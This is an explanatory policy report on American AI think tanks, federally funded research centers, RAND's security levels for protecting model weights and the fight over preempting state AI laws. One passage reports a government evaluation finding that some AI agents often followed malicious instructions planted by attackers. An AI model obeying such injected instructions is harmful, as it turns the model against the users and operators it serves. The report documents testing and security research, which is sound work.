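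Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from the PLA's requests, which show it trying out AI in almost every kind of operation, with particular attention to American strengths at sea and in space. Probasco and colleagues also found signs that the PLA wants chips designed in the United States and uses Chinese language models trained on American chips. They concluded that looser export controls would help the PLA modernize. Someone could accept this conclusion and still doubt that AI will transform the economy.

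Supporters also argue that delay is expensive. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee published a joint report comparing Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, to Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress heard warnings about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and billions of dollars. A company can often replace a model more easily than a telephone network, but the comparison explains why security analysts want to act before they have proof of harm.

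People who accept the argument still disagree about what to do. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) stresses the controls' limits in its title. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compare strictly enforcing the controls to bargaining over them with China, and expect an outcome between the two.

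The priorities can also conflict. After a House committee reported in 2024 on Chinese universities' military ties, the University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley ended partnerships with Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua. Ending them may protect some research, but American AI also depends on researchers born in China. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions could isolate American scientists. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick says the "sledgehammer approach" has momentum "because it's easy".

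### Does the argument feed a race?

The main objection is that treating AI as a contest makes the contest more dangerous. An early version came from within the security establishment, in *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. He argued that technological superiority does not guarantee security, because a country with the best technology can still suffer an accident or get into a war that nobody planned. He gave the First World War as an example of what can happen when several powers adapt to new technology at once. Open Philanthropy cited him when explaining its grant to CSET, and added that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make such risks much worse.

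An earlier study by CSET itself offers some evidence for this. It found that the PLA regards the United States as a "strong enemy" but also as a role model for AI. If that is right, each American military AI program gives the PLA both a reason to hurry and an example to copy. American analysts then find the PLA's response in Chinese procurement records and recommend that the Pentagon move faster.

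Critics also say that the focus on competition with China crowds out other concerns. For example, the order that Trump declined to sign in May 2026 was meant to improve security, but it was opposed on the grounds that its 90-day review would help China. The same argument could be made against almost any rule that slows companies down, including rules on discrimination or privacy that have little to do with China.

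Some security researchers have used national security as an argument for regulating AI rather than against it. When Congress considered a ban on state AI laws in 2025, Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Mina Narayanan of CSET wrote in *The Hill* that the ban would stifle innovation and endanger national security, because both depend on the kind of governance that states were already building. This argument may persuade legislators who care mostly about China. Its weakness is that it justifies protecting people only where doing so also helps the country compete.

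Defenders of the national-security approach reply that the rivalry would exist without them. They argue that the PLA would keep buying AI even if American think tanks stopped reading its contracts, and that a government that knows what its rival is doing may be less likely to overreact. Many of them also work on the danger of escalation. Probasco and colleagues recommend talks with China about the responsible use of AI in military decisions. They think binding commitments are unlikely but hope for shared norms and minimum technical standards. The Institute for Security and Technology, which opened a center on strategic stability in September 2026, studies AI in the command of nuclear weapons and is working on a communications system to help governments keep a crisis from becoming a war.

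This is a good defense of the researchers, but politicians can use a finding about Chinese military AI without the advice about talks that came with it. The defense also leaves open how Beijing would respond if the United States held back. Supporters of competition expect China to take advantage, while critics think it might slow down too. Procurement records show what the PLA wants to buy but can't settle this question, so the talks that Probasco and colleagues recommend may be one of the few ways to answer it.

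## What do RAND, other federally funded centers and government's own analysts do?

The researchers who studied the Chinese military's purchases for CSET had to work from public notices, while staff at a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) can also see secret government files and companies' confidential data. The United States had 41 of these centers in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026).

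Only ten of the 41 FFRDCs produce studies and advice, as think tanks do, and RAND runs four of those. Another 26 are laboratories, such as Los Alamos, and five help agencies engineer complicated systems. FFRDCs spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, but more than half of that money came from the Energy Department, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

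### What an FFRDC gains and gives up

An agency may sponsor an FFRDC only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, the center gets unusual access to data, employees and facilities. In return it must be objective, avoid conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor.

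An FFRDC also can't compete with other organizations for federal work, except for contracts to run an FFRDC. If the Air Force wanted advice on which of three companies' AI systems to buy, the companies would be reluctant to show their designs to an adviser who might later compete with them. But the ban need not apply to the center's parent organization, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* (2026), so RAND can compete for contracts outside its FFRDCs.

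A sponsoring agreement lasts up to five years, and the agency can renew it after a review. Some relationships last for decades. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Edwards (2016) reported that RAND received an Air Force contract in 2016 worth up to $231.3 million over five years, with no competing bids.

Researchers can more easily give a sponsor bad news when they don't have to compete for every project. But the sponsor decides whether to renew the agreement, and at the Defense Department it must approve each FFRDC project before work begins. Researchers therefore probably have more freedom in what they conclude than in what they study. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2019 that the department's five study centers all had conflict-of-interest policies that met the rules.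 That is reassuring about financial conflicts, but it is weak evidence about whether researchers soften their findings to please a sponsor.

The sponsor can also affect what the public gets to read. The regulation requires every sponsoring agreement to cover certain subjects, such as the center's mission and what happens to its assets if it closes, but publication isn't one of them. RAND's policy is to publish its research openly, but it can't publish classified work, so outsiders can't check that work.

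Consulting firms have long complained that FFRDCs take work the firms could do. A Pentagon advisory board agreed in 1997 that the lack of competition was unjustified for much of the work. Another board concluded in 2016 that there were often still good reasons to use an FFRDC, such as avoiding conflicts of interest. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from creating new FFRDCs, and it also caps the staff time that existing ones can spend on the department's work. Officials told GAO in 2018 that demand far exceeded the cap, so they had to postpone some projects to later years. Such delays are especially harmful in AI, where a question can be out of date within a year.

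### RAND's four FFRDCs and CAST

RAND runs four federally funded research and development centers, three for the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) and one for the Department of Homeland Security. They do only studies and analysis.

| FFRDC | Main sponsor | Examples of its subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Project AIR FORCE | Air Force | Air and space power, threats, new technology |
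| Arroyo Center | Army | Strategy, training, weapons development |
| National Defense Research Institute | Office of the Secretary of War | Defense strategy, intelligence, buying weapons |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Department of Homeland Security | Disaster preparedness, threats, new technology |

RAND's best-known work on AI came from outside these four. Its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) grew out of two earlier centers, the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center, which studied biological threats and emerging technologies. According to RAND, donors support much of CAST's research, and its staff can start projects without waiting for a client. Open Philanthropy was one of the donors to CAST's predecessors. It gave $6 million to be spent at the discretion of Jason Matheny, RAND's president and the founder of CSET.

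CAST studies how much computing power and electricity frontier AI needs, how to protect models from theft, and whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. It runs Canary, an initiative on biological and other risks, with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It is also developing AI analysts to do some of its research.

CAST can choose its subjects and publish its results more freely than an FFRDC can, but donations don't entitle researchers to see classified information. The Meselson Center had to work around this limit in its study of how to stop people from stealing AI models.

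### How RAND built its security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is about protecting a frontier model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Sella Nevo and five co-authors focused on weights partly because they take up terabytes, which makes them easier to guard than secrets an engineer can memorize, such as a model's design.

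The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six national-security officials. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribed employees, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these. In a few cases the evidence was not public, and the researchers relied on the word of several experts.

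The experts rated how likely each group was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with ordinary defenses. The researchers used the ratings to decide which protective measures each security level should include. For example, if only the two strongest groups could use a method, the measures against it first appear at level 4.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
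| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND told readers of its newsletter that companies could immediately let fewer people see the weights, set up programs to catch disloyal insiders and pay outsiders to simulate attacks. SL5 was out of reach in 2024, and the researchers expected companies to need help from national-security agencies to achieve it.

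The evidence is better for the lower levels than for the higher ones. Experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers but disagreed much more about state capabilities, physical break-ins and spies. Most of them commented on fewer than half of the methods, and the final scores are rough averages that also reflect their written and spoken remarks. The researchers thought they might be underestimating the threat, because the most advanced operations often stay secret for years. The study gives companies and officials a common way to talk about security, but it doesn't show that a company with all the SL4 measures would keep state hackers out.

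### Who uses the levels now

Google DeepMind (2025) began recommending security levels for models that reach particular thresholds of dangerous ability. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), recommends "Security Level 2+" for a model that could greatly help with a biological or cyber attack. This level is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and SL4 for one that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI.

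Google has adopted RAND's goals for each security level but not its lists of specific measures. This is a reasonable reading of the report, because RAND described the lists as informational and not a complete standard. But it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Google has reached a level. Google may also accept weaker security if other companies protect similar models no better.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or that could automate the work of large research teams. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone, because it believes that if careful companies stop to add protections and others don't, the careless ones will set the pace. Anthropic did promise "moonshot" research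 into stronger security, and announced in April 2026 that it had started those projects. A version of METR's example framework for AI companies was stricter, making SL3's goals the minimum.

So companies have adopted RAND's scale much more readily than its expensive top-level measures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains this in economic terms, saying that each extra layer of protection costs more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to society rather than to the company that pays. A company also can't run its own counterintelligence service or negotiate with foreign governments. The paper concludes that SL5 requires government help.

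The SL5 Task Force is trying to work out what Security Level 5 (SL5) would involve, and wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as building on RAND's work. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips. It acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency.

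The draft proposes that companies keep their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on how fast data can leave would stop a thief from copying the weights even if every other defense failed. In 2024, RAND assumed that frontier models must be online to serve customers, which makes them hard to isolate. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to soon do research inside the company, where they are easier to isolate.

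It would still be a burden, because the limit on outgoing data might prevent training one model across several distant sites. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without the government's powers. Nevo has called for the government to do more and, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

RAND has since turned to some of the secrets it set aside in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 ways to steal the techniques that make AI models better, and five levels of protection against them. Someone can give away a technique in a short conversation, so the main defense is to limit how many people know all of it. At the top levels, this could mean restricting travel, remote work and how researchers talk to each other. That could slow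 the research the company is trying to protect, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each organization to decide which secrets justify these restrictions.

Most organizations that use AI don't have a frontier model to protect. For them, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) suggests safeguards for each stage of an AI system's life.

### MITRE, the Software Engineering Institute, IDA and CNA

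MITRE is a nonprofit that runs several FFRDCs and does much more engineering than RAND. Its main contribution to AI security is ATLAS, a public catalog of the methods attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS is a counterpart to ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Nevo and colleagues drew on both but made their own list because they were concerned only with theft. ATLAS is more useful to a security team that wants to know what an attacker might try, while RAND's levels are more useful to a manager or official deciding how much protection is enough.

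Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Pentagon, according to the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers*. The institute has coordinated responses to software security problems since 1988, and in 2023 it set up a team to do the same for AI.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) advises the Pentagon's leadership and runs a separate center for the National Security Agency. Its researchers have reviewed methods for testing autonomous systems, which are hard to test because they can behave differently in situations the testers never tried.

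CNA runs the Navy's Center for Naval Analyses, which dates from 1942, according to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*. CNA's Russia specialists published a long study of AI in Russia in 2021. Their work fills a gap because American research on foreign military AI is mostly about China.

### Congress's own analysts

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) works only for Congress. Its analysts answer members' questions in confidence and write reports that explain a subject without recommending what to do. Gallo's report on FFRDCs is typical. It covers complaints that the Energy Department supervises its laboratories too loosely and complaints that it micromanages them, without choosing between them. This neutrality helps both parties trust CRS, but members have to go elsewhere for advice on how to vote on an AI bill.

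The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates how agencies spend money and carry out the law, and it makes recommendations. In 2022 it found that the Pentagon office in charge of policy for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) lacked yearly information on the centers' performance, and it recommended requiring their sponsors to provide it. In 2024 it found that the Department of Homeland Security was judging its own FFRDCs from incomplete surveys of the officials who used their work. These findings show that some of the centers' largest government clients weren't checking their performance carefully, but they don't show that the research was bad.

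GAO also published a framework in 2021 for auditing the government's use of AI. It lists questions for auditors to ask about who is responsible for a system, what data it relies on, how well it performs and whether anyone keeps monitoring it. This approach is more useful for reviewing systems an agency already uses than for assessing a bill about models that don't exist yet.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

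The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the executive branch. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and put more emphasis on security and American competitiveness.

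CAISI produces evidence that a think tank would struggle to get. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found that AI agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The measurement is useful, but it came from a department that also promotes American AI exports. Outside researchers could repeat much of the work because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. They can't repeat tests of unreleased American models, so the public depends on what CAISI and the companies choose to publish about them.

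### The office that Congress closed

Congress used to have another source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw the office. Its staff consulted outside experts and set out the options for Congress. A full assessment often took more than a year.

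Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink the government, and they started with Congress's own budget. OTA cost about $22 million a year. Critics said it was slow and duplicated work others could do, and some conservatives still resented its skeptical reports on President Reagan's missile defense plans. Its defenders replied that a single good report could save far more than the office cost. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to bring it back, but the final budget left the money out.

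GAO took over some of the work and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. But the House had also cut its committee staff by about a third in 1995, which left fewer people in Congress with time to study technical subjects. When members needed to understand AI, many turned to think tanks, universities and companies.

OTA's closure explains only part of that demand. CSET opened more than 20 years later, and many of its readers worked in executive agencies that had never depended on OTA. OTA also took a year over each report, so it would have had trouble keeping up with AI. But it could still have helped Congress judge outside advice, much of which came from organizations with their own views on how far the government should regulate.

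## What do think tanks that favor light regulation argue, and what have they achieved?

The R Street Institute in Washington is one of several American think tanks that worry more about hasty regulation than about AI itself. In May 2024 Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there, proposed that Congress temporarily stop most new regulation of AI. Within a year the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

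### The case for regulating lightly

Thierer starts from "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try a new technology without asking officials first, and that the law should deal with harm when it happens. His model is the American internet. In the 1990s a Republican Congress and the Clinton administration chose not to create a regulator for online business. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the digital economy made up 10% of US output by 2022. The example is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the growth came from light regulation and how much from America's investors, universities and large market.

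Supporters of light regulation want officials to try existing law first, including the rules on deceptive business practices, civil rights, product recalls and compensation for injuries. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argues that legislators can often fill a gap in existing law with a rule that covers all similar systems, whether or not they use AI. Such a rule targets the harm and doesn't depend on a definition of AI that may soon be out of date.

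Existing law, though, mostly works after the damage is done, and only if somebody notices. A job applicant may never find out that a program rejected them because of race. Compensation is also little use after a catastrophe, so the institutes that study advanced AI want some rules to apply before a model is released.

Thierer also wanted Congress to rule out licensing. A license might cost a startup nearly as much as it costs Google, but the startup has far less income to pay for it. An established company also has experts who can advise the regulator on what the license should require. A law intended to restrain the largest developers could therefore protect them from competitors. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. Not all large companies want the protection, either. For example, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against even a voluntary testing order in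 May 2026, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

Their last argument is that complying with 50 different state regimes would be costly. State bills define terms such as "developer" and "high-risk" inconsistently, and many differ even on what counts as artificial intelligence. A company that sells nationally has to understand them all. Thierer also warns of a "Sacramento Effect", in which California's rules spread beyond its borders. These two complaints are partly in tension, because if every company followed California, there would be one demanding set of rules instead of 50 conflicting ones.

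### Libertarians, growth advocates and Trump's allies

The Cato Institute, R Street and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University are the most libertarian of these organizations. Libertarians tend to distrust government help for an industry as well as restrictions on it. When the White House published its proposals for AI legislation in March 2026, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* praised them but objected to grants and tax incentives for small businesses that adopt AI. The group reasoned that the technology will succeed without federal encouragement if it is as good as its supporters think.

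The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Abundance Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation care more about growth and building things. ITIF, for example, has long supported public spending on research and industry. The labels are loose, however. *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025) calls the Abundance Institute libertarian.

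The America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded in 2021, and the much older Heritage Foundation are closer to the president's political movement. Many people in that movement distrust large technology companies. Heritage has backed federal legislation on children's online safety that many libertarians regard as a threat to free speech. But people move among these organizations. Thierer, for example, worked at Heritage, Cato and Mercatus before he joined R Street.

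### From a think tank's website to the House floor

Thierer called his proposal a "learning period". It would give small companies room to grow while policymakers found out which problems needed new laws. The R Street Institute's *Getting AI policy right through a learning period moratorium* set out the original version, in which Congress would limit new federal rules as well as state ones but leave states some of their traditional responsibilities, such as education, insurance and policing.

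His two precedents were the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from singling out online business for special taxes, and a 2004 law that kept federal regulators from burdening commercial human spaceflight. Congress made the tax law permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight restriction runs until 2028. Both were much narrower than a pause on rules for AI, a technology that affects nearly every industry.

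Thierer presented the idea to a congressional committee in June 2024. On April 3, 2025, he sent it to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose chairman, the Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie, had asked for views on state AI laws. On May 11, Guthrie released budget legislation that included a moratorium. It barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*.

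This was much broader than the 2024 proposal because it blocked states from enforcing laws they had already passed, but narrower because it placed no limit on new federal rules. The R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* records that Thierer praised the provision but said he had written none of it. The timing suggests that he influenced Guthrie's committee, though its members may have wanted a moratorium anyway.

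Even some supporters of the moratorium didn't expect it to get far. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, later called it "a messaging amendment" and said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). The House passed the whole budget bill 215 to 214 on May 22, after adding an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties.

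### Why the Senate removed it

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule lets senators challenge any part of such a bill that doesn't directly affect the budget. Saving a provision that fails the test takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. Obernolte therefore argued that the moratorium would protect $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems with AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans push for 10 year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The Senate version instead put states' internet grants at risk, which gave some Republican senators another reason to dislike it.

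Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate. The compromise would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Blackburn then withdrew her support and proposed removing the moratorium entirely. She said states should keep their power to protect people until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, Hendrix (2025) reported in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*.

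Opposition to the moratorium was less complete than the July 1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the compromise collapsed, and the only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the wider budget bill. The moratorium had too little support to survive, but the vote doesn't show that 99 senators opposed every form of preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law.

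### The split on the right

Cruz blamed the defeat on opponents including China, California's Democratic governor and "radical left-wing groups". PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* pointed out that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also objected. Some valued laws their own states had passed. Others believed on principle that Washington shouldn't overrule a state legislature, especially when Congress had no national law to replace the state laws.

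Conservative family-policy groups opposed the moratorium for a different reason. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that works on marriage and childhood, wanted states to be able to protect children from harmful technology. Libertarians may see a state law on chatbots for teenagers as an obstacle to innovation, while social conservatives may see it as one of the few protections parents have against a very powerful industry.

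Populists have gone further and called for federal controls on AI. In May 2026 former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president signed a letter asking him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. The conservative group Humans First organized the letter. Kahn reported that 79% of Republican voters in a poll that same week favored government safety tests before release. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, and support might have been lower if the questions had mentioned slower progress or higher costs.

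The White House has tried to bring the two sides together. In June 2026 it offered Congress a trade that would override state AI laws and also enact the Kids Online Safety Act, age-verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns unauthorized digital copies of people (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). Blackburn had complained a year earlier that the moratorium would let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and the offer included protections for the first two. But free-speech groups objected. Concessions that win over social conservatives can drive away some of preemption's libertarian supporters.

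### Preemption without Congress

Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025. The following month Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". The order said some state laws should be exempt from preemption, including those on child safety, data centers and states' own purchases of AI.

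A president can order federal lawyers to sue a state but can't repeal its laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each federal move, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of those moves was the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement, in July 2026, that federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The center replied that the commission has no such power.

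Colorado changed its law before any court could settle the question. In 2024 the state passed broad rules against discrimination by AI systems, and Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public and drops many testing requirements. Supporters of light regulation can count this as a success, but the lawsuits aren't the only explanation, since Polis, a Democrat, had worried about the law's effect on innovation even when he signed the original.

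In Congress, Obernolte now works with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have preempted certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to disclose risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. The act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in those three areas, but states could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI.

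The next dispute is over whether a federal law should set a ceiling, which state requirements can't exceed, or a floor, which lets stronger state laws stand. Trahan called for a floor in November 2026. Opponents of a patchwork of state laws would then lose much of what they want from a federal law, because companies would still have to follow 50 legislatures. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but in Cato's view the result need not be strict regulation. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026) argues that any bill must survive a possible veto from a president who prefers light rules, which leaves room for a modest law.

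Advocates of preemption have so far won over the White House but haven't obtained a statute, and the next president could undo what they gained through executive orders. It's also hard to separate the think tanks' influence from that of companies that wanted the same thing, some of which donate to them. OpenAI wrote in favor of preemption shortly before the December order, and Bloomberg reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz influenced the order's contents, according to *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), a list by the Revolving Door Project, which is strongly critical of both companies.

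### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Think tanks can also influence policy when their staff take government jobs. Dean Ball was a research fellow at Mercatus and wrote a newsletter on AI policy. In February 2025 he argued in the newsletter that state bills on AI discrimination would bring European-style regulation to America. Thierer cited the article in his comments to Guthrie's committee. In April 2025 Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he became the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan.

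The Revolving Door Project describes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as a co-author of the plan and doesn't mention Ball. Both accounts can be right, since senior appointees approve and sign documents that their staff write. The plan followed Ball's side of the debate on deregulation and state AI laws. It combined light regulation with support for safety work, calling for better tests of AI systems and more research into how they work.

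Ball left the government in August 2025, weeks after the plan came out, and joined the Foundation for American Innovation. He has since argued that federal law should preempt some state laws and require the largest developers to be open about safety.

In about six months, Ball went from criticizing state bills in a newsletter to writing national policy. That is much faster than persuading Congress to pass a law. But Trump had already ordered a plan to strengthen American dominance in AI, and officials presumably hired Ball partly because his views suited that aim. Another drafter might have produced a similar plan, perhaps with less about testing.

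### Does a patchwork of state laws harm innovation?

Much of the evidence for the patchwork argument comes from counts of bills. Thierer reported more than 900 AI-related bills in the first three months of 2025, against 743 in all of 2024. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025) reports that a group that supports regulation counted nearly 600 bills to regulate AI in 45 states by mid-May. The counts probably differ because a bill can concern AI without regulating it. Neither count measures the burden on companies, since legislatures reject most bills they consider.

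The content of the laws matters more than their number. Lichfield reviewed a database of state legislation and found that most of it limited how people use AI, not how developers build it. Alabama and New Hampshire, for example, banned political campaigns from using AI-generated deepfakes. Such laws differ from state to state, as speed limits do, but they hardly affect a company that trains models. Rules on how to build a model are harder to comply with because a developer can't easily make a separate version for each state. Lichfield therefore supported a narrow moratorium on state rules for developers and opposed the House's broad one.

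Critics most often cite Colorado's original law, but it can't show what compliance costs because the state postponed it and then replaced it before it took effect. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, did take effect, and there is evidence that its paperwork has been hard on small companies. However, the GDPR applies the same rules across the European Union, and a single federal law could be just as burdensome.

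Defenders of state laws can cite California, which has passed more AI legislation since 2016 than any other state and is still home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is also weak evidence, because the state had the companies, investors and engineers long before it had the laws. Companies would also gain little by leaving, since a state's rules generally apply to anyone who does business there. For the same reason, a study comparing investment in strict and lenient states would miss much of the laws' cost.

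Waiting to regulate also has risks. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, warns that premature rules can push investment in unproductive directions that are hard to reverse later, which supports Thierer's case for a pause. But he also cites a model by the political economist Steven Callander, in which a new industry gains political power while policymakers are still learning about it. If they wait too long, the industry may be strong enough to write the rules itself. Lichfield adds that legislators can learn more if 50 states try different laws than if none do.

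The two sides also disagree about how Congress would respond to a moratorium on state AI laws. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argued that state laws give Congress an excuse to do nothing, so a moratorium would force it to act. Blackburn expected the opposite, and wanted federal protections in place before states lost their powers. Since the moratorium failed, states have kept passing laws and members of Congress have written several federal bills. This is some evidence that state laws don't stop Congress from working on AI, though none of the preemption bills has passed.

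The evidence makes a real burden plausible, particularly for small developers facing conflicting rules about how to build models, but nobody has measured it well. States may also be able to reduce it without Congress. Thierer suggested in 2024 that states could agree on common rules if a national law proved impossible. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, now promotes a similar idea under the name "reverse federalism", getting large states such as California, New York and Illinois to pass compatible laws. The Revolving Door Project sees this as a way to water down those laws.

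## What do institutes concerned with rights and present harms contribute?

AI Now, Data & Society, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute study how AI already affects people at work, at school and in their dealings with the state. Like the R Street Institute, they often start from existing law, such as the ban on racial discrimination in hiring. Because people often can't tell when a program has broken the law, much of the institutes' work aims to get companies and public agencies to examine their systems and publish what they find.

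### The five institutes

CDT is the oldest of these institutes, founded in Washington in 1994 to defend free speech and privacy on the early internet. It is also the most like a conventional Washington think tank. Its lawyers comment on bills and file briefs in court, and it surveys students, parents and teachers about technology in schools.

The researcher danah boyd founded Data & Society in New York in 2014. Many of its staff are social scientists who interview and observe the people a technology affects. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker started AI Now at New York University in 2017. It has since become independent and focuses on the power of large technology companies. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who later led it, had both advised Lina Khan when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission.

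DAIR is much smaller. Timnit Gebru founded it in 2021, a year after she left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. In one DAIR project, the Data Workers' Inquiry, people who label data and moderate content for AI companies investigate their own workplaces.

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. The institute studies AI in public services and what the public thinks of it. In a 2025 survey it ran with the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people in the UK said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in an earlier survey.

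### Their main instruments

In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organization works out whom a system could harm before using it. AI Now proposed in 2018 that public agencies should list their automated systems, assess them, let outside researchers study them and give the public a chance to object. The Ada Lovelace Institute designed a version in 2022 for companies that wanted medical images from the National Health Service. A company would write down what could go wrong and discuss it with patients, and a committee would read the results before deciding whether to release the images. Because the committee can withhold the images, the company has a reason to take the assessment seriously. Without such a check, an organization can use an assessment merely to justify a decision it has already made.

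In an audit, an outsider tests a system and reports the results. Audits work only if the auditor can get the data and somebody acts on the findings.

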